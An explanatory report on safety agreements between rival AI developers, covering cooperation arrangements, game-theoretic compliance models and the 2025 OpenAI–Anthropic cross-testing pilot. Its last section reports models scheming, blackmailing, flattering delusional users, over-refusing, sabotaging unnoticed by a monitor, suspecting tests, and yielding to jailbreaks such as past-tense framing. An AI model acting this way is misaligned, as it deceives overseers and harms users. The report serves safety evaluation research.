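# Safety agreements between rival AI developers and how compliance can be checked

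## What rival AI developers can agree to do together

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and they compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They also cooperate on safety by publishing research that rivals can use, passing on warnings, testing each other's models and making joint pledges. By September 2026, the heads of several were talking publicly about slowing down. A safety agreement, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which developers accept duties of this kind towards each other, whether or not it is legally enforceable. A developer has to decide whether joining is worth what it gives up and, once it has joined, find out whether the others are complying.

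OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) appear in most of these arrangements. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Microsoft, a large cloud computing provider, also train models and take part in some of them. Elon Musk's xAI, which the press now often calls SpaceXAI, makes Grok. Outside the companies, a non-profit named METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete without help, and the UK government tests models through its AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has become less clear whether rivals can treat CAISSI as a neutral referee. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked by November to report informally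 to a White House office.

### Some technical terms

A developer's most closely guarded possession is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. API access lets outsiders send requests to the owner's servers and receive answers without getting the weights. It still carries a risk for the owner, because a rival that collects enough answers can use them to train its own model to copy some of the original's abilities, a process called distillation.

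A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, and it often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Its later stages commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and the behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent.

A safety evaluation is a test for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. It consists of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it and found that they mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use. Scale kept the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests in training and then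 score well without being any safer. A good test therefore has to be kept secret, and a developer that uses one on a rival's model takes some risk of exposing it.

### Why competitors share safety work, and why they hold back

An accident at one developer can harm all of them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists burdensome regulation of the industry among the consequences of releasing an unsafe product, and such rules would apply to careful firms as well as careless ones. Developers also face the same attackers. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models with small changes, and a group that has tried to steal one developer's weights has good reason to try another's.

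In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers pool some of their red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Pooling would spread the cost and give smaller developers a team they could not otherwise afford. They also warned that if all developers rely on the same attackers with the same habits, they may all miss the same flaw and wrongly believe their systems are safe.

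Askell and colleagues make a more general argument. Safety work takes time and money. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that trims its safety work to move faster puts the others behind and gives them a reason to trim theirs. Once all have done so, they hold roughly the same places as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems, and each would have preferred that nobody trimmed. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues grant that this may not be true of AI. They also ask why drug companies, which care about speed too, do not ruin each other's safety standards in this way. Their best guess is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

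Developers hesitate to share information about their own accidents because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the firm that describes an accident gets the bad press while everybody benefits from the lesson. They proposed that a neutral third party collect such reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, knows the problem from practice. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Firms will tell a rival less about an incident if doing so also obliges them to tell a regulator.

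Safety findings can be hard to separate from trade secrets. A warning that a new model can help with a dangerous task also reveals that the model exists, and perhaps something about how its developer trained it. A rival may also use what it learns and share nothing in return. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, including low exposure, which means that a developer loses little if the other side fails to reciprocate. Exposure varies greatly between arrangements.

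### A ladder of arrangements

The arrangements can usefully be ordered by what each developer exposes, from a finding it has chosen to release to its market position.

Publishing safety findings requires the least cooperation. The developer shares a finding with everyone, including rivals, but it chooses which finding to publish and needs nobody's consent. A developer can also send a one-way warning to one rival or to all of them, without asking for anything in return. The recipient learns that the sender knows of a flaw or a threat, and often how the sender found out.

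In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information with one another about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Members may use what they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These include improving their own threat detection and generating training data to close a known safety gap, but not making a better product. According to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

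In a cross-test, one developer runs safety tests on a competitor's model, so the model's owner no longer chooses what the competitor learns about it. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating such a deal in September 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), which cites a report by the technology news site The Information. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would keep the other's data.

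Common standards go further, because a developer that adopts them lets others write some of the rules for its work and may have to show an assessor how it follows them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

Mutual restraint, the top of the ladder, means that developers agree to delay a release, limit a training run or hold off on one altogether. A company that stops while a rival carries on can lose its lead. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree not to undercut each other on safety and still compete as hard as ever in research. An agreement to slow the research itself limits competition directly, so it is the arrangement most likely to interest a competition authority.

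| Arrangement | What a breach looks like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | A promised report never appears, or leaves out a bad result | Anyone can see a missing report; usually only employees know of the omission |
| One-way warning | A developer sits on a flaw it had promised to disclose, or a recipient exploits the warning | The staff of the company at fault |
| Pooled information | A member takes and gives nothing, or uses the material to improve its products | Other members may notice the silence; the misuse happens inside the recipient |
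| Cross-test | The tester keeps answers for distillation, or the owner supplies a specially prepared model | The owner's logs show what the tester asked but not what it kept; the tester can compare the model with the one on sale |
| Common standards | A developer claims to conform but skips or weakens a test | An assessor with access to the records, otherwise the staff |
| Mutual restraint | A developer releases early, or trains in secret | Everyone sees a release; staff, and perhaps the owner of the data centre, see a training run |

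A promise to delay a release is far easier to check than a promise to stop training, although both are forms of mutual restraint. Omissions are hard to detect in any agreement, because a warning that was never sent leaves nothing for the other side to find. Brundage and colleagues noted this problem with incident reports. A company that shares them regularly gives evidence that it finds and admits its failures, but nobody can tell from the reports whether it has shared them all.

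### Contracts, pledges and norms

Developers can take on the same duty in quite different ways. A contract is legally binding. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed their cross-test deal as a contract and OpenAI then kept Anthropic's data in breach of it, Anthropic could sue, provided it found out. The rules of a standards body can bind in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues cite the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which obliges companies holding patents essential to a standard to license them on fair terms. A company that refuses may face claims for breach of contract and under competition law.

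A pledge is public but not legally binding. Its force comes from the embarrassment of breaking it, so the wording matters a great deal. In December 2026, the White House met with companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It then announced a set of dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reproduces. The signatories "committed to" having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, which means a company could miss that second target and still claim to have kept its pledge.

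A norm is a shared expectation that people follow without signing an agreement. In computer security, for example, researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly tell the manufacturer first and give it a limited time to respond before going public. Not everyone in the field agrees on the details, and courts don't enforce the practice, but people who ignore it face criticism from their peers. Brundage and colleagues looked for a comparable norm in AI in 2020 and found none.

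Actual arrangements do not always fit a single category. The Frontier Model Forum describes its information-sharing agreement as voluntary, yet the members signed it, and it restricts what they may do with the information. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, raises the question of how the agreement would be enforced, if at all, but leaves it unanswered because the full text was not public. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a member would owe the others for a breach.

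### Trust, verification and enforcement

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their report, dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but few outsiders could tell whether any of them acted on those principles. The group came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google, and the report grew out of a workshop in April 2019. One of their questions was how a developer could check that its competitors follow good practice and do not cut corners to get ahead.

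*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" hardly qualifies. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes much closer, since an auditor can compare the protocols with the logs. The report asks for more evidence than developers usually gave, but not for mathematical proof. It describes three sources of evidence. Institutions could supply some through outside auditors or shared incident reports. Software could keep a record of how a developer built and tested a system. Hardware could record how much computing power a project used, or protect data in a way that others could confirm. Most of the methods now proposed for checking agreements between developers have a precursor on that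 list.

Verification here means getting evidence, beyond a party's own word, that it is doing what it promised. Trust is a judgement about the party itself. Brundage and colleagues borrow the social scientist Diego Gambetta's definition, by which trusting someone means thinking it likely enough that they will help, or at least do no harm, to consider cooperating with them. Evidence can raise or lower trust, but a developer can also trust a rival without any, for example because their research teams have worked together for years. Enforcement means imposing consequences on a party that breaks its word. Heavy contractual damages are of little use if nobody can detect a breach, and even perfect monitoring does not help much if a party caught cheating loses nothing. Brundage and colleagues said plainly that verification would not be enough alone and that some important claims cannot be verified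 at all.

Arms control shows that making an agreement, checking compliance and punishing violations can be separate. No authority stands above the states that sign a treaty. The treaty records what they agreed, and some treaties add inspections so that each side can see what the other is doing. The states must punish violations themselves, and they mostly rely on the threat of responding in kind. Developers who exchange pledges are in a similar position. They can respond to a violation by ending their sharing, leaving the arrangement or telling the public. The arrangement can also start to collapse before anyone has cheated, because developers fear that others will.

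On one reading of its history, arms control tends to work when there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when the parties can check on each other, and when only a few of them need to join. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so the last condition is the easier one to meet. A clear line is harder to draw, because a model that is better at finding software flaws is better at both fixing and exploiting them.

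## Deciding whether to share safety work or join an agreement

Two developers are considering a deal. Each would run an agreed set of safety tests before releasing a new model, and neither could see straight away whether the other had run them. Each can keep the deal (cooperate) or skip the tests and release sooner (defect). Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, turns this decision into a calculation. It needs a number for how good each outcome is for a developer:

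| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Developer defects | 5 | 1 |

The numbers have no unit and serve only to compare the outcomes. They illustrate the simplest form of the collective action problem over safety work. Both developers do better if both run the tests than if both skip them, but if only one runs them, it pays for the tests and loses customers to the other while it is still testing. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

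### A single round

If the developer thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, it can expect 3p from cooperating and 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. Defecting is therefore always better, by 1 + p. This advantage grows as the developer trusts its partner more. If it is sure its partner will cooperate (p = 1), it gets 5 by breaking the deal and 3 by keeping it.

Now suppose that a lone defector has a 0.75 chance of being detected and that detection lowers its payoff by 4, perhaps through damages or lost access to its partner's findings. The expected loss is 3, so the expected payoff of lone defection falls from 5 to 2. Defecting now yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, while cooperating still yields 3p. Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means when p is greater than 1/2. The choice now depends on trust, and a developer should keep the deal if it thinks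 its partner is more likely than not to keep it.

The chance of detection, q, and the penalty, F, affect the decision only through their product. Cooperation requires p to exceed 1/(qF − 1), and no amount of trust is enough unless qF is greater than 2, the amount a lone defector gains over mutual cooperation. If the chance of detection drops to 0.5 and the penalty stays at 4, even a developer that is certain of its partner has no reason to prefer keeping the deal. Raising the penalty to 6 would bring the threshold back to 1/2.

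*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar term in its model of a repeated race between two teams. When both teams skip precautions and only one escapes detection, that team takes the whole benefit of the round and the other gets nothing. Askell and colleagues cite a rough real-world comparison from American industry, where the nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

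### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Developers usually deal with each other more than once, so a partner can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate in future. This example uses the original payoffs, with no separate penalty, and assumes that the partner discovers cheating after k rounds and then never cooperates again. The discount factor, d, is the weight a developer gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. If d is 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 now.

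A developer that always keeps the deal gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). One that cheats from the start gets 5 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round after that, for a total of (5(1 − d^k) + d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/2.

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Smallest d that makes the deal hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
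| 2 | about 0.71 |
| 4 | about 0.84 |
| 12 | about 0.94 |

d^k is the present value of one point received when the cheating is discovered. Cheating is worthwhile if discovery comes so late that the cheater values a point then at less than half a point now. If a round lasts a month and d is 0.9, a check deters cheating if it finds it within six months but not if it takes seven, so even a thorough annual audit would come far too late.

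Frequent but unreliable checks can do better. If a check after each round has a chance q of exposing a cheat, the deal holds when d is at least 1/(1 + q). A check that exposes a cheat one time in four therefore requires a d of at least 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 required by an audit that never fails but takes three rounds.

Ending cooperation for good is a harsh response, and it is dangerous when evidence is unclear because a false alarm would destroy a deal that both sides were keeping. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop an error or misreading from setting off a cycle of distrust. But a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear if it cheats.

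### Where the model can mislead

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 5, d^k would have to be at least 3/4. With monthly rounds and a d of 0.9, the partner would then have to discover cheating within two months instead of six. A developer should try several sets of numbers and be wary of a deal that works only with the most favorable ones.

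Most arrangements also have more than two members. The Frontier Model Forum has six, so each depends on five others. If each of the five independently has a 0.9 chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is 0.59. At 0.85 each, it drops to 0.44. Punishment is also harder to target, since a member that stops sharing in response to one cheater also hurts the members that kept their word.

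The repeated-game argument depends on there being a next round. A developer that gains a decisive lead before its cheating is discovered may no longer care whether its partners cooperate. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress could make the situation more like a single round, even without a sudden breakthrough. They also consider the opposite case, a race with no finish line, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead and their future dealings still matter. The discount factor has to reflect uncertainty about whether later rounds will matter, as well as ordinary impatience.

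Real companies can invest more or less in safety, so they do not always face a simple choice between cooperating and defecting. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may fall short without intending to, or that its partner may be unable to tell whether it has.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from the same kind of payoff table, with letters instead of numbers. Each factor corresponds to one term of the model. The last column starts from the version with a penalty, where the payoffs are 3, 0, 2 and 1 and the developer needs p to be above 1/2.

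| Factor | Term | What could improve it | Change that lowers the threshold to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust: confidence that others will cooperate | p | Evidence of how the partner behaves | None; it raises p itself |
| Shared upside: a large gain from mutual cooperation | 3 | Joint research; customers who pay more for safety | From 3 to 4 |
| Low exposure: a small loss from cooperating alone | 0 | Sharing in small steps | From 0 to 0.5 |
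| Low advantage: a small gain from defecting alone | 5, or 2 after the expected penalty | Fines, liability, better detection | From 2 to 1 |
| Shared downside: a bad result if everyone defects | 1 | Liability; customers who avoid unsafe products | From 1 to 0.5 |

Lowering exposure by half a point helps as much here as raising the shared upside by a whole point. A developer that doubts its partner expects to end up cooperating alone quite often, so the outcome in that case matters a lot to its decision. It therefore makes sense for wary rivals to start by sharing something they would lose little by giving away, such as a finding they were going to publish anyway. Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness gradually, because this limits what anyone can gain by defecting at each stage.

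The factors also affect each other. Two closely matched companies have more to gain from cutting corners, and each knows this about the other, so trust falls as the advantage of defecting rises. Trust can also grow, because a company that sees another trust it more has reason to return that trust.

### What happens when rivals know more about each other

In this model, evidence about a partner raises trust. But some evidence can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level,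 and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% when both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but this lowers the risk by less than close races raise it, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front. Adding teams can also raise the risk. When no team knows any capability, it rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

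The result has exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. The result also rests on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything and that the team with the best score always wins, with no role for luck.

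Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that last assumption. In their model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology, how much a lead improves the odds of winning depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of victory when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, because rivals that discover a wide gap compete less. They also find that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. This seems relevant to AI companies, since a runner-up also releases its models.

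In an agreement between developers, what a compliance check reveals matters as much as how reliable it is. In both models, the troublesome information is about capability. A developer could in principle supply evidence that it ran its safety tests without disclosing how well its next AI model performs. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building the trust an agreement needs.

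*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which people choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices bring faster progress at a growing private risk. The experiment tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race and, as the title states, falling behind drove unsafe choices. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from players in an idealised game, but the finding is still a reason to watch the members of an agreement that are losing ground as closely as the leaders.

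Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a more conditional result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models competing states. If the two states are highly hostile and the one that is behind is fairly capable, it will cut corners on safety to try to win. If they are only moderately hostile, or it is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

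### When safety knowledge leads to more risk-taking

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a developer chooses to release a cautious version of a system, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, over a more powerful version with a 20% chance. A partner then shares a technique that halves the powerful version's risk to 10%. If the developer now considers that risk acceptable and releases the powerful version instead, the chance of a disaster doubles from 5% to 10%. Economists call this response risk compensation. If the technique had cut the powerful version's risk to 3%, everyone would have been safer even after the switch.

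Sharing safety work is more dangerous between rivals on fairly good terms than between hostile ones. Stafford and colleagues explain that hostile competitors are more willing to use risky versions of a system anyway, so a safety improvement is more likely to make those versions less dangerous. A less hostile competitor may still be holding risky versions back, and a modest improvement can persuade it to use them. Before sharing a safety technique, a developer would want to know what the recipient has so far been unwilling to release, and why.

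A developer can also share its work in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by staying in. When the rewards of winning are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

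### Choosing what to share, and with whom

Shared knowledge may also reach people who want to do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would soon have the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. The benefit to defenders depends on the same factors, and also on whether a remedy exists and how quickly it can spread.

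Computer security is a favourable case for disclosure because a software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to its users automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

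Detection tools do not always solve the problem, and sharing them can help attackers. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to study how to recognise them. When the team used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised as fake, the remaining ones were harder to detect, and anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, though they set aside the wider benefits of open science.

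That argument is mostly about publication, but rival developers can also share work more narrowly. They can share an idea without the code, or a warning without a working attack, and only with companies able to act on it. Private reports work well for jailbreaks because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once. It cannot do this for copies of model weights that people have already downloaded. Some discoveries are so dangerous that even a private warning needs careful handling.

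Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that the same analysis can cover people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. A competitor in a hurry could well do either.

### Safety work that also improves products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety work with commercial value. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then uses these predictions as the score in reinforcement learning, which trains the first model to give answers people like. Safety researchers wanted a way to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down exactly, but the method also helped make ChatGPT a useful product.

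In early 2023, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that many safety proposals more ambitious than RLHF use the same ingredients. He wrote that companies would have adopted the method eventually, and that simpler ones, such as imitating good examples, worked nearly as well. He also thought delay had a downside, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would then come more abruptly. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

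Critics saw a much larger effect. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of additional investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. The reply was that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it had a convenient, free interface and the public was surprised at how good language models had already become. The two sides later came closer on the arithmetic. If total investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion, another $10 billion would add 2–5%, which might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The commenter still thought this money did more harm than average, because more of it went directly into building general AI.

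These figures are guesses, and people mainly disagree about whether there was a good substitute for RLHF. OpenAI had trained one model on written demonstrations and answers that people had rated highly, and a later one with RLHF. Comparisons reportedly showed a real but modest improvement, although the two models may also have differed in other ways. The commenter replied that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved too badly to be a viable product, but this argument relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The evidence does not settle whether sharing RLHF was a mistake, but it makes the largest claims on either side hard to defend.

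Christiano's argument that others would have adopted RLHF anyway is common, and any developer can make it about its own work. Shevlane and Dafoe would have developers set aside the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Timing still matters, because arriving early may increase the good done by a safety method or the harm done by a product that speeds up the race.

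The case also shows how hard it can be to apply a rule like the Frontier Model Forum's ban on using shared material to improve products, because the same RLHF training run can make a model both safer and more useful.

### Questions to ask about a proposed agreement

1. What exactly would count as a breach, and could a member commit one by accident?
2. What does the developer lose if it keeps its word and the others do not, and could it begin with a smaller step?
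3. Is the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of detection, larger than what a lone cheat would gain?
4. How long could cheating go unnoticed, and would the other members still be able to respond in time?
5. How many members have to comply for the agreement to be worth having, and what happens if one leaves?
6. What would the checks reveal besides compliance, such as a member's progress or its trade secrets?
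7. Who could misuse the shared material, would they soon have it anyway, and can the recipients act on it first?
8. Could it improve a competitor's products, or persuade that competitor to release something it has so far held back?

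## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling, so neither had to expose much to its rival. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. In 2026 the two companies discussed a legally binding version, but press accounts differ on how far they got.

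### How the pilot worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered directly, and the Claude models could do either. All six models are long out of date, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the results appeared, so the scores now matter less than the testing methods.

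Both companies used the public API, which any paying software developer can use, but they relaxed some safeguards for each other. Commercial models often have filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and these would have cut many tests short. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, stress that Anthropic's results therefore describe OpenAI's models and may not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Access was also unequal, since Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI was able to quote passages of Opus 4's.

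OpenAI tested whether the models obey the business that deploys them when a user pushes them to do otherwise, whether they resist jailbreaks, whether they invent facts, and whether they scheme, which here means lying, cheating or deliberately underperforming. For the scheming tests, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research built 13 artificial situations and ran each 100 times. In one, a model can get a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would give a much better result.

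Anthropic was more interested in long, strange, high-stakes conversations. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and made up the setting, starting from 250 short scenario descriptions. Claude then scored the transcripts, and Anthropic's researchers read some of them. The researchers also used hand-built scenarios in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone, and tested whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a second model noticing.

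### What the tests found

The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty about facts. With web search switched off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of OpenAI's questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made many more false statements. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, though GPT-4o did best overall. In a general knowledge test, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they attempted an answer.

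Anthropic's tests suggested nearly the opposite about which models refuse too much. o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The findings are compatible because OpenAI asked factual questions, while Anthropic asked for help in extreme scenarios, such as security work on a company's internal systems. But someone who read only one report could easily have misjudged which models were more cautious.

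OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The reasoning models from both companies mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. The Claude models' main weakness was that they sometimes answered a harmful question when the user put it in the past tense, as if asking about history. In another test, the models had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. The most successful attack was to calmly claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, which worked on all but one of the models. Sonnet 4 did far better on this test with reasoning switched off than Opus 4 did with reasoning on.

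Anthropic's most worrying results concerned misuse. When the testers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 standing instructions that encouraged them to comply, both models gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and bombs or planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough to get it. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

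Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional, often after first suggesting they seek help. But o3 had lapses too. When a simulated cancer patient claimed an oncologist was poisoning them, it gave detailed advice on collecting evidence and never questioned the increasingly implausible story.

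OpenAI's scheming tests showed almost no difference between the two companies' models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the models schemed in fewer than 25% of runs on average. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did noticeably worse. In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with the others. Bowman and colleagues treat the blackmail results as proof that the models can blackmail, not as a measure of how misaligned they are. They found no model egregiously misaligned, and judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models.

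### What a rival can learn from such a test

It is unclear whether either company found a serious flaw that the other had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, including illicit advice and sycophancy. It welcomed the less familiar scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic had already seen Claude do this, and the pilot showed that OpenAI's models occasionally do it too. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude. Companies have a reason to say they already knew about a flaw that a rival found. A later cross-test could show which findings were new if each company gave a third party a list of its models' known flaws before testing began.

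Each company also learned something about its own tests. OpenAI used an automatic grader to decide whether a model had resisted a jailbreak, and at first the Claude models seemed somewhat less resistant than o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the answers and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away elderly and disabled tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully and treat them all alike, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

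Differences in tools caused similar problems on Anthropic's side. Its main testing software, built for Claude, made models request tools in plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, typically by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. The software also failed to preserve a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Bowman and colleagues think this explains much of why the Claude models were considerably better than OpenAI's at secret sabotage. OpenAI's models might have been more capable of sabotage with better tools.

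The companies also designed many of the tests around their own models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed most of its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic wrote its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. A rival's model may do well on such a test only because it has different weaknesses. The companies also used different settings. OpenAI mostly tested Claude with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic switched it off for its large set of conversations. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

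Some models suspected that they were being tested. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, Opus 4 reasoned that the situation might be a test of its decisions under pressure. When o3 was given an impossible programming task, it concluded that the task was probably a honeypot, a trap to see whether it would cheat. If a model behaves well because it suspects a trap, the tester learns little about how it behaves otherwise. Two models could also get the same score even though one recognized the tests far more often.

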